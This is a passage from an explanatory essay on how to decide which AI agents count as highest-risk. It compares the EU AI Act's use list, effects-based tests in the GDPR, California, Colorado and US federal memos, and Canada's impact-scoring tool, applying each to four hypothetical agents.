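# Which AI agents should count as highest-risk

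## What an AI agent is and what a highest-risk label would trigger

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. Companies sell agents that fill in web forms, write code, screen job applicants and answer customers. Much of this work is harmless or easy to undo, but an agent can also stop a family's welfare payments or run equipment whose failure injures people. Regulators and researchers disagree about how to identify such agents, and about whether they should need permission before anyone uses them or a supervisor while they run. Here, the "highest-risk class" means the agents that would be subject to these requirements. It differs from the "high-risk AI system", a legal category in the European Union's 2024 AI Act.

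### How an agent works

AI agents have no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the wording of two leading companies. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes language models that direct their own process and choose their own tools. EU law does not define the term. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* treats agents like any other AI system and reports broad agreement only that an agent takes in information from its environment and carries out actions that may affect that environment.

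A thermostat meets that minimum, so most writers also require planning over several steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counted a system as an agent only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer as well as read them, and take on new tasks. The last requirement, generality, suits a survey of office products but would exclude a system built to run one pumping station, so a definition meant to cover both should not include it.

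An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model reads standing instructions from the agent's developer, the user's goal, and descriptions of the tools it can use, such as a web search, a database, a payment service or the control interface of a pump. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is text that names the tool and its inputs. An ordinary program outside the model then runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the agent reaches a set limit. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions.

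The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which it chooses how to reach its goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how often a person steps in. An agent that may search every file in a company without asking, but may not change any of them, has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space.

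Unlike an agent, a program that only outputs a score takes in one set of data, returns one number or label, and stops. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a program that rated suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, and left the decision to officers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that officers frequently followed the rating. They could still have ignored it before acting, whereas an agent can act without giving a person that chance. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the user sets the goal and the agent works out the means, which makes the agent's actions hard to predict.

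Most agents have a provider and a deployer. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines the provider as whoever develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer as whoever uses it under its own authority, except for private use. A city that buys an agent from a software firm, for example, is a deployer. The same article defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The two roles are harder to separate on platforms such as HubSpot's Breeze, where a business fills in templates to make its own agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that neither the platform nor the business then fully controls or sees what the other contributed.

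### Four test agents

Four invented agents make it easier to see where the rival tests for the class agree and where they part.

(a) The benefits agent works for a city welfare office. It reads applications, looks up income records, then grants a payment, stops one, or refers the case to a caseworker. Nobody reviews the cases it does not refer.

(b) The hiring agent finds, ranks and messages candidates for a vacancy. A recruiter clicks "approve" on its proposals. IMDA describes similar real recruitment agents from the company X0PA, whose customers keep human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection.

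(c) The waterworks agent reads the sensors of a treatment plant and adjusts pumps and chemical dosing around the clock. It makes no decisions about named people.

(d) The office agent has a browser, an email account, the ability to run code, and access to payments. It is a general-purpose agent, meaning one sold for whatever tasks its user sets. It may sort receipts one day and do the hiring agent's work of ranking job applicants the next. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. IMDA advises organisations not to deploy OpenClaw in its default form in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

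### Harm to rights and harm to bodies

The benefits agent and the hiring agent mainly threaten people's rights. Fundamental rights are the basic entitlements that a legal order guarantees to everyone. In the EU they include human dignity, the right to life, the protection of personal data and freedom from discrimination. Agents affect these rights mostly through consequential decisions, meaning decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a job, a loan or a benefit. The waterworks agent's work, by contrast, is safety-critical, meaning that a failure can kill or injure people or do serious physical damage. The two categories overlap, since life is a right. The EU AI Act includes both in its definition of a "serious incident", which covers death and serious harm to health, breaches of the law that protects fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption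 of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm to rights can go unnoticed because it often spreads over many people, each of whom sees only one refusal. Reed and colleagues recount that the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and that its recovery of their supposed debts did serious long-term damage. The parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, years after the first families had to repay. People may also not know that a machine made a decision about them, which the EDPS gives as one reason for supervising such systems.

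Physical failures are usually easy to see. In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. In Boeing's 737 MAX, flight-control software pushed the nose down unexpectedly and pilots struggled to override it. One aircraft crashed in 2018 and another months later, in 2019, which shows that people can see a failure without understanding it.

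This contrast is only a tendency, and there are exceptions on both sides. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Students received their results on the same day, and the government dropped the algorithm within a week. Conversely, a waterworks agent that slightly underdosed a disinfectant could make people ill for some time before anyone traced the cause.

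Still, the tendency affects which duty would help. A supervisor who watches the benefits agent case by case may find every refusal plausible, because a bias shows up only in the totals. Comparing outcomes between groups could reveal it, but at the waterworks, totals would come too late to prevent harm.

### Approval before use

The lightest duty before deployment is self-assessment. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the AI Act's version. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its design and development process matches that documentation. This is a conformity assessment, which is a check that a system meets legal requirements. It is not approval in the strict sense, because that requires a decision by someone other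 than the provider.

An outside conformity assessment adds that second party. In the EU this is a notified body, an organisation officially authorised to test and certify, which reviews the provider's quality system and documents. Outside assessment is less common than the phrase "high-risk" suggests. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 43*, as amended in 2026, providers of systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes employment and critical infrastructure, assess themselves unless the use is biometric. Providers of biometric systems may also assess themselves if they have fully applied the official technical standards. AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment rules for the product. The European Commission's *Article 43*, which shows the text before the amendment, lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but the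 Commission must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity.

Where a licence is required, an activity is unlawful until a public authority permits it. Reed and colleagues give two British examples. Financial firms need authorisation before they may offer specified services, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up certification for self-driving vehicles and their operators, including what amounts to a driving test for the vehicle. A licence can therefore apply to the firm or to the machine. For the benefits agent, the authority would vet the welfare office in the first case and the software in the second.

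An approval can also become outdated. The EU AI Act calls for a new assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A provider that replaces the language model under an agent may well be making such a change. An agent's behaviour can also shift as it accumulates interactions, which Reed and colleagues discuss as "runtime behavioural drift". This is harder to catch because nobody has modified the system.

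None of the Act's duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the start date given with the EU AI Act's *Article 14*, which covers human oversight, is 2 August 2028.

### Supervision while the agent runs

Under the closest form of supervision, a person must approve each action before the agent takes it. IMDA also describes looser arrangements, in which a person approves significant steps, such as a payment, or only critical ones, such as deleting a database, or approves nothing but may audit the agent's work afterwards. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy falls somewhere in the middle. By default, it reads files freely but asks before it edits one or runs a command.

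Under monitoring, the agent acts without waiting, while a person or another program watches and can interrupt. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses the customary labels, calling a human "in the loop" when they take an active part in the decisions and "on the loop" when they watch and step in if something looks wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act, in the text Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires a "stop" button or something similar that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

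The difficult part is stopping an agent in a safe state. Halting the office agent halfway through a spreadsheet does little harm. But if someone halts the waterworks agent, the pumps stay at their last setting unless another controller takes over, and halting a benefits agent stops its payments. Users also can't assume they will have a stop button. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of their 30 products at the end of 2025. Four products that run autonomously had no documented way to stop them, and two browser agents gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had begun. These figures are based on what companies publish, not on tests, so some undocumented controls may exist.

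Later review means reading the logs after the agent has acted. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, lets an agent resolve password resets and similar requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every other week. That works because anyone can undo a password reset. Real-time oversight, by contrast, requires the power to stop or change an action while the agent runs. EDPS considers this stage potentially the most consequential because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect.

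### Two ways to get the class wrong

Any test for the highest-risk class will sometimes flag harmless agents and sometimes miss dangerous ones, and a change that reduces one error tends to increase the other. When dangerous agents are rare, even a good test flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 agents in 1,000 are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The class then contains 18 dangerous agents and 98 harmless ones, and the test misses two dangerous agents.

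Labeling a harmless agent highest-risk wastes money and time, and the delay can do damage. Kandikatla and Radeljić note that human review may delay decisions in medical emergencies, and a waterworks agent that had to wait for approval during a pressure drop would have the same problem. IMDA warns that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. People who must approve many requests also grow tired and start to trust the machine. Reviewing the 98 harmless agents would therefore make supervision of the 18 dangerous ones worse.

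An agent that the classification misses goes into use with no outside check and perhaps no one monitoring it. Reed and colleagues observe that systems outside the AI Act's categories fall largely outside the Act, so such an agent can be subject to few duties under it. General law still applies. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the tax authority's defence that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but only after the harm had occurred.

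Scaling duties to risk reduces the effect of mislabelling a borderline agent in either direction. EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere.

The two errors also harm different people. If the class is too wide, the burden falls first on providers and deployers, along with anyone who would have had a faster service. If it is too narrow, the harm falls on benefit claimants, job applicants and people who drink the water, most of whom had no say in the agent's use. One way to express the trade-off is that a duty is worth imposing when p × s × r is greater than c, where p is the probability of harm, s its severity, r the share of it that the duty would prevent, and c the burden of the duty. The EU AI Act defines risk by probability and severity alone. But if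 r is close to zero because the supervisor approves everything, the label adds a burden and protects almost nobody, however dangerous the agent. Estimating s also requires a judgement about how a thousand wrongly stopped benefits compare with one poisoning.

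## The view that a list of uses should decide

Supporters of a list want the legislature to estimate the probability and severity of harm once for each use, because nobody can do it separately for every agent on the market. The legislature would name the uses it considers dangerous enough, and any system meant for one of them would count as highest-risk. The EU AI Act uses such a list, in its Annex III, to classify stand-alone AI systems.

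### The case for a list

The main attraction of a list is certainty before launch. A firm planning a hiring agent can check whether hiring is on the list before it writes any code. A test of capability or behaviour can't give an answer that early, because somebody has to build the agent and measure it first, and the result may change when the provider replaces the underlying model. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the most detailed official reading of the list. Its chapter on Annex III calls the list exhaustive, so a regulator may not stretch it by analogy to cover a product with no listed use. A classification also has the same effect in every member state. That matters for a law which the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes as fundamentally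 product safety legislation, and which stops member states from adding their own restrictions unless it expressly allows them.

A list also leaves a political choice to politicians. An engineer can't measure whether wrongly refusing an asylum claim is worse than wrongly refusing a loan. In the EU, the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose the sensitive areas by ordinary legislation. The Commission may add uses within those areas but can't create a new area. Under the amended text in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), either institution can block an addition by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

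The third argument is that a use stays the same when the technology behind it changes. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when automated hiring mostly meant software that scored CVs. A hiring agent serves the same use, so it falls under the same entry without any amendment. This seems right from the applicant's side, since missing out on the job does the same harm whichever kind of software was involved.

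The list provides less certainty than this suggests. It fits on a few pages, but the table of contents of the draft guidelines explaining it goes up to page 147. Some of the distinctions are narrow. For example, the list includes AI systems that score the creditworthiness of a natural person, and the European Commission counts sole traders as natural persons. Yet the Commission's own example excludes a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. A provider of credit software would probably want a lawyer's opinion on that distinction, but a lawyer can give one before the product exists, which most rival tests don't allow.

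### How Annex III works

The Act has two routes to high-risk status. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the systems in Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas.

| Area | One listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely, for example by their faces on surveillance cameras |
| Critical infrastructure | Serving as a safety component in the supply of water |
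| Education and vocational training | Deciding who gets a place at a school or university |
| Employment and management of workers | Recruiting or selecting job candidates |
| Essential private and public services | Judging who is eligible for essential public benefits |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping authorities to examine asylum applications |
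| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a court to research facts and law |

A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a listed use, even if it has other purposes, unless the provider can rely on the Article 6(3) exemption for minor or preparatory work. The provider must check for a listed use before putting the system on the market. A connection to a listed area is not enough. For example, software that plans shifts for a court's cleaners has some connection to the administration of justice, but it serves no listed use in that area.

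The test does not depend on how a system works, so agents are not a separate category. The European Commission considers the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model sufficient to cover them, and an agent meant for a listed use is high-risk, like any other system with that use. An agent with no listed use is still subject to the ban on harmful manipulation and, if it interacts with people or generates content, to the Act's transparency rules. Under a separate part of the Act, the Commission can consider autonomy and tool use when it decides whether an agent's underlying model poses "systemic risk", which gives the model's provider extra duties. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has invited bids for work on testing their safety and security.

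The draft guidelines address one way agents could avoid being classed as high-risk. A firm could split a hiring agent into one that reads CVs, one that summarises them and one that ranks the summaries. The first two might look like harmless clerical tools. The European Commission would treat linked agents that jointly serve a listed purpose as a single system, and an exemption for one agent would not help if the agents together influenced key aspects of the decision.

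The Act now also mentions agents. The 2026 amendment added codes that describe which technologies an outside assessment body is competent to check, and one code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". The code doesn't assign a level of risk. It matters only for systems that an outside body assesses, and few of the uses in Annex III involve such an assessment.

### What high-risk status requires

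Most of the duties fall on the provider, which must look for foreseeable risks and reduce them throughout the system's life. For the hiring agent, one such risk is that it might rank women lower for technical jobs. Training and testing data must meet quality criteria, and the provider must write technical documentation and give deployers usable instructions. The system must log events automatically, allow a person to oversee it, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also have a quality management system, monitor the product after sale, and report serious incidents.

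Deployers have fewer duties. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A public body such as the welfare office must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

Logging is probably more useful for agents than for the scoring programs the drafters had in mind. The benefits agent may read five databases before it stops a payment, and without a record of those steps, a caseworker who receives a complaint has little information to work with. The log's usefulness depends on its detail, since a log showing only the final decision would not help.

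Providers assess their own compliance for everything in Annex III except biometric systems, so these requirements do not amount to permission from a regulator. The Act also does not require a person to approve each of an agent's actions. The closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

High-risk status in the EU therefore carries weaker duties than a highest-risk class with prior approval or live oversight would. This is a criticism of the duties, not the list, because a legislature could keep Annex III unchanged and require a licence for half of the uses on it. A supporter of listing can accept that the EU requires too little and still hold that agents should be classified by use.

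### When the duties start

The duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, 16 and 12 months later than first planned. The European Parliament and Council cite late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The standards matter because a provider that follows an official one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

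A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If one unit is sold before the rules start, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. A private employer could keep using an unchanged hiring agent dating from November 2027 with no duties under these rules, though agents rarely stay unchanged for long.

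The guidelines are also late. The Act required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on its help desk for the Act, set 23 July as the end of the consultation, with formal adoption to follow. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in the draft. Providers can still expect market surveillance authorities to use it as their starting point.

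### Adding a use to the list

Article 7 of the Act sets two conditions for a new entry. The use must fall within one of the eight areas, and its risk must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission must weigh eleven criteria to judge the second condition.

Several of the factors describe the system and its use: its intended purpose, how widely people use it or are likely to, what data it processes, and how autonomously it acts, including whether a person can override it. Two concern the harm it has already caused and the harm it could cause, including whether that harm would reach many people or fall mainly on one group. Others concern the people affected. The Commission considers whether they depend on the outcome and cannot realistically opt out, whether they are vulnerable or on the weaker side of an imbalance of power, and whether anyone can easily correct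 or reverse the result. It weighs all these factors against the system's benefits and the protection that EU law already gives.

Under Article 7's reversibility criterion, the Commission cannot treat an outcome as easily reversible if it harms health, safety or fundamental rights. A caseworker might restore a stopped benefit within a week, but that doesn't undo a rent payment the family may have missed in the meantime.

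Under Article 7, the Commission may consider how autonomous a kind of system is, but only when deciding whether to add its use to the list. Once the use is listed, a fully autonomous agent and a simple scoring program have the same status. A critic who sees autonomy as the main source of danger will think this is backwards. A defender would answer that considering autonomy when the list is written lets it inform a general rule and spares each provider an argument about how autonomous its product is.

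### Does the list keep up?

A list can only contain uses that somebody has thought of. This is an old complaint, but agents make it more pressing because the user of a general-purpose agent can invent a new use in an afternoon. Defenders reply that the EU's list, Annex III, can be amended. The clause reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 112* requires the Commission to consider each year whether the list needs amending. If it does, the Commission can add a use without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a measure it issues under powers the legislature has given it.

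The first of these reviews, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out on 20 May 2026 and proposed no additions. The Commission had consulted member states and received 547 responses to a public consultation. Around 20% of respondents suggested new uses, wider entries or new areas. The Commission had also examined 3,791 incidents recorded by a monitor that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, compiles mostly from media coverage.

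The incidents are the best available test of whether the list has gaps. The European Commission found that about 30% of them deserved a closer look, and that a third of those, roughly 380, probably belonged to one of the eight areas. The listed uses covered a substantial portion of those 380, but "a considerable number" fell within an area without clearly matching any use. Many of these were political disinformation campaigns. The Commission gives no exact figures because the summaries in the database were often too short to classify an incident with confidence.

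Other candidates from the consultation included software that screens tenants, collects debts or offers emotional support. The Commission put all three on a list for further monitoring. Its reasons deserve some weight. The duties for high-risk systems had not started to apply, so it was hard to show that the existing list had failed. Many member states thought changes were premature, and Article 7 requires evidence of comparable risk, so public concern alone is not enough.

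Even so, the review was slow for a yearly exercise. It appeared almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The report does not discuss AI agents, and its incident data stopped at 31 May 2025, before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent that July.

EU law can change faster. The same report found that the Act's bans did not cover systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. In July 2026 the Parliament and the Council added such a ban, which took effect on 2 December. They had to pass legislation because the Commission cannot change the bans by itself. The Commission does have the power to change the uses listed in Annex III, but it had added none, and the July amendment did not change them either.

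How much the delay matters depends on what is new. If an agent takes over a task already on the list, such as ranking applicants, the list needs no update and the defenders' reply holds. A new task within an existing area needs a delegated act, which the Commission could adopt within months if persuaded. Debt collection might be such a case, as the Commission thinks it could fit under essential services or justice. The defenders' reply is so far untested for tasks of this kind. A use outside all eight areas is much harder to add because it needs new legislation. The yearly review does not solve that problem, and the Commission's first scheduled review of the areas themselves is not due until 2 August 2028.

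### How the list sorts the four agents

The benefits agent is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential public benefits and to grant or withdraw them. Some respondents to the consultation complained that the entry does not mention social welfare by name. This is unlikely to help the provider, because the European Commission counted an algorithm that flagged housing benefit recipients for fraud among the incidents the list probably covers. The entry also covers private firms acting on an authority's behalf, so outsourcing would make no difference.

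The hiring agent is also high-risk, even though a recruiter clicks "approve." In the draft guidelines, the European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for, though it may help show that the system's task is minor enough for the exemption. So the list puts the hiring agent in the same class as the benefits agent, which stops payments without human oversight.

The waterworks agent is in a listed area, but it is high-risk only if it counts as a safety component of the water supply. An agent that only times the pumps to save electricity would normally not be high-risk. Several respondents wanted the entry to cover any system that keeps infrastructure running, but the Commission has promised only to monitor the matter.

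The office agent's class depends on how its provider describes its purpose in documents and advertising, because ranking job applicants is a listed use and sorting receipts is not. Two office agents with the same model and tools could therefore end up in different classes.

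## The view that the effect on a person's rights should decide

Under the EU's list, the office agent's risk class depends on how its provider describes it. An effects test is based on what the decision does to the person who receives it. A family that loses its housing benefit is in the same position whether the office used a language model, a scoring program or a spreadsheet formula. Supporters of this test therefore want the duties to depend on what the person loses, whatever the sector or technology.

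### The case for looking at the effect

Courts have long treated human officials this way. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most Canadian federal departments, describes procedural fairness as a legal principle that requires more protection when a decision matters more to someone's rights and interests. A driver who disputes a parking fine may get only a letter, while someone facing deportation can expect a hearing. There seems to be little reason to use a different scale for software that does an official's job.

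An effects test also works better for new uses than a list does. Tenant screening is still not listed in Annex III, but an effects test would cover it without anyone having to add it, because losing a home is a serious effect.

The drawback is that the effect often becomes clear only when someone uses the system. A welfare office knows that its agent stops payments, but the firm that sold it a general tool may not. An effects test therefore tends to place duties on deployers and gives providers less early certainty than a list does.

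A law of this kind must specify how much the software has to contribute to the decision, as well as which decisions are serious enough to count. Legislators use phrases such as "substantial factor" to describe the software's contribution, and the EU's Court of Justice addressed the question in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

### Legal or similarly significant effects

The best-known version of this view is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where the contract or consent exception applies,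 the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

The EU's national data protection authorities explained the two halves of the test in joint guidelines, revised in 2018. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal rights or status, or their rights under a contract. Examples in the guidelines include refusing child benefit or housing benefit that the law grants, cancelling a contract and denying citizenship. The benefits agent meets this half of the test every time it stops a payment.

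The second half covers decisions that do comparable damage without changing a person's legal position. Nobody has a legal right to a particular job, for example, so rejection usually leaves an applicant's legal position unchanged. The authorities look at whether the decision could significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the impact is prolonged or permanent, and whether it could exclude people or discriminate against them. Their examples are decisions about credit, health services, employment and university admission. Most targeted advertising falls below the threshold, but they would treat advertisements that exploit a known weakness, such as gambling advertisements aimed at people in debt, differently.

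Under Article 22, no authority approves the benefits agent before use, and the protection depends largely on a claimant realising that a machine made the decision.

### California and Colorado name the decisions

Two American states have made the effects test more precise by listing the kinds of decision that count. California's rules for automated decisions apply to "significant decisions". According to the law firm Wyrick Robbins' guide, *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-Making Technology Regulations*, these are decisions to provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or contract work, or healthcare. The rules expressly exclude advertising. They are part of the state's consumer privacy law, which covers businesses, so they do not apply to a city welfare office.

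Colorado's list is longer, but the state replaced its first law before it began to apply. That law, a 2024 act on "high-risk" AI systems, was due to apply from 30 June 2026. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor, Jared Polis, signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. That date still stood on 20 November, when Zweifel-Keegan (2026) pointed out in *A view from DC* that California's rules begin to apply on the same day.

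The new Colorado law covers "consequential decisions", meaning decisions about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in one of seven domains. These are education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. A worse price also counts if it is likely to deny the person access in practice. The general definition does not depend on the kind of technology used, and PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revision as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its real-world outcomes.

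The law excludes routine scheduling, customer service triage, advertising and content moderation, which seems sensible. But it also excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention. If a court reads that exclusion broadly, the law might not cover an agent that wrongly marks a claimant as a fraudster, even though it would cover one that wrongly judges the same claimant ineligible.

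The duties are modest. A deployer must tell people that it uses the system. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must explain in plain language what the decision was and what part the system played. The person affected can correct wrong data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". No one needs permission to deploy a system. The 2024 act had gone further by requiring steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

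Even these duties are contested. The state published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and said it would concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC, a privacy organisation, pressed for stronger rules at the same public hearing.

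### How US federal policy merged rights and safety

The US federal government applied an effects test to its own agencies' use of AI, and at first it treated harm to rights separately from physical harm. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued memo M-24-10 in March 2024. The memo classed an AI system as "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. A system was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets, and a system could fall into both categories.

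Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply a common set of practices to both groups. They had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and have someone independent of its development evaluate it. Once it was running, they had to monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and tell the public about it. For rights-impacting systems, agencies also had to look for discrimination and reduce it, consult the groups affected, notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, offer human review and, where practicable, let people opt out.

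In April 2025, under a new administration, OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21, which has a single category called "high-impact" AI. The category covers effects on rights and access to services, as well as on health, safety and critical infrastructure. Agencies had a year to introduce pre-deployment testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and feedback from users and the public. The new memo dropped the separate duties to look for discrimination, notify people of adverse decisions and offer an opt-out.

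A single category is simpler to administer, and it spares an agency from arguing about which label fits. But without the notice that the 2024 memo required, a claimant may never learn that there is something to appeal. The two kinds of harm also need different remedies. Letting people opt out can help a claimant facing an automated decision, but it can't help people who live below a dam with an automated control system. A merged category can still work if the duties inside it vary, but most of what OMB removed was that variation.

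Under both memos, an agency must stop using a system that does not comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Neither memo requires approval from outside the agency.

### Canada turns the effect into a score

Canada, unusually, calculates a score for the seriousness of an automated decision and requires permission above a certain score. A federal department must complete a questionnaire when it starts to design a system and again before putting it into use. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the method, which is simple enough to do by hand.

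1. The department answers 65 risk questions. Each answer has a number of points, and the total is the raw score R, which can reach 169.
2. It answers 41 questions about safeguards, such as audit trails, bias testing and routes of appeal. The total is the mitigation score M, which can reach 77.
3. If M is at least 80% of its maximum, which means 62 points, the department deducts 15% from R. If M is lower, it deducts nothing.
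4. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the level.

The discount is therefore all or nothing. A department with 61 mitigation points gets no reduction, and one with 62 gets the same reduction as one with 77.

The level then determines which duties apply. The table lists the two duties that matter most for a highest-risk class, as they stood in the directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Who may make the final decision | Approval needed to operate |
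|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | The system | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | The system | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Other duties increase with the level. From Level II, the department must have at least one qualified expert review the system, post a notice in plain language and explain each refusal to the person concerned. Level III adds staff training courses and plans for when the system is unavailable. Level IV requires review by at least two experts. The government amended the directive in June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes increased transparency and strengthened testing and the accountability of senior officials.

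Level IV comes closest to the highest-risk class because ministers outside the department must agree before the system runs. At Level III, the department's own most senior official gives the approval. That official is independent of a software vendor, but not of the office that wants the system.

The score also measures more than the effect on a person. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact, so a system that reads sensitive files from many sources can gain points even if its decisions are minor. Under the instructions, departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that knows little about its own system gets a lower score.

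### Scoring the benefits agent

The directive does not bind cities, so suppose that a federal department runs the benefits agent. The points below are estimates for each area, drawing on two assessments that departments published using an earlier version of the tool.

| Area | Maximum | Benefits agent | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 | Vulnerable clients, high stakes, public scrutiny |
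| System | 17 | 9 | An outside firm built it, and it has several functions |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 | A language model whose reasoning is hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 1 | Social assistance is the only category that applies |
| Impact | 52 | 37 | Full automation, use of discretion, months without income |
| Data | 55 | 25 | Personal data from several linked databases |
| Total | 169 | 94 | |

A raw score of 94 is 56% of the maximum, which puts the agent at Level III. The deputy head would have to approve the system, and a person would have to make every final decision, so the agent could not run as designed.

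If the department has thorough documentation and earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to about 80, or 47%, and the agent drops to Level II. It may then stop payments without human review, and no one has to approve the agent. The same drop occurs for any raw score from about 86 to 99. The safeguards that earn the discount have some value, but a good audit trail does not replace the caseworker Level III would have required.

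The result also depends on the scorer's judgement. A scorer who gave the impact area ten fewer points would place the agent at Level II without any discount. The agent would need about 127 points to reach Level IV without the discount, which is hard to imagine for a system that only decides on benefits.

### Three welfare programs that went wrong

The evidence that effects matter more than technology comes mainly from three welfare cases that predate today's agents. In each case, a government used software to find people it had supposedly overpaid.

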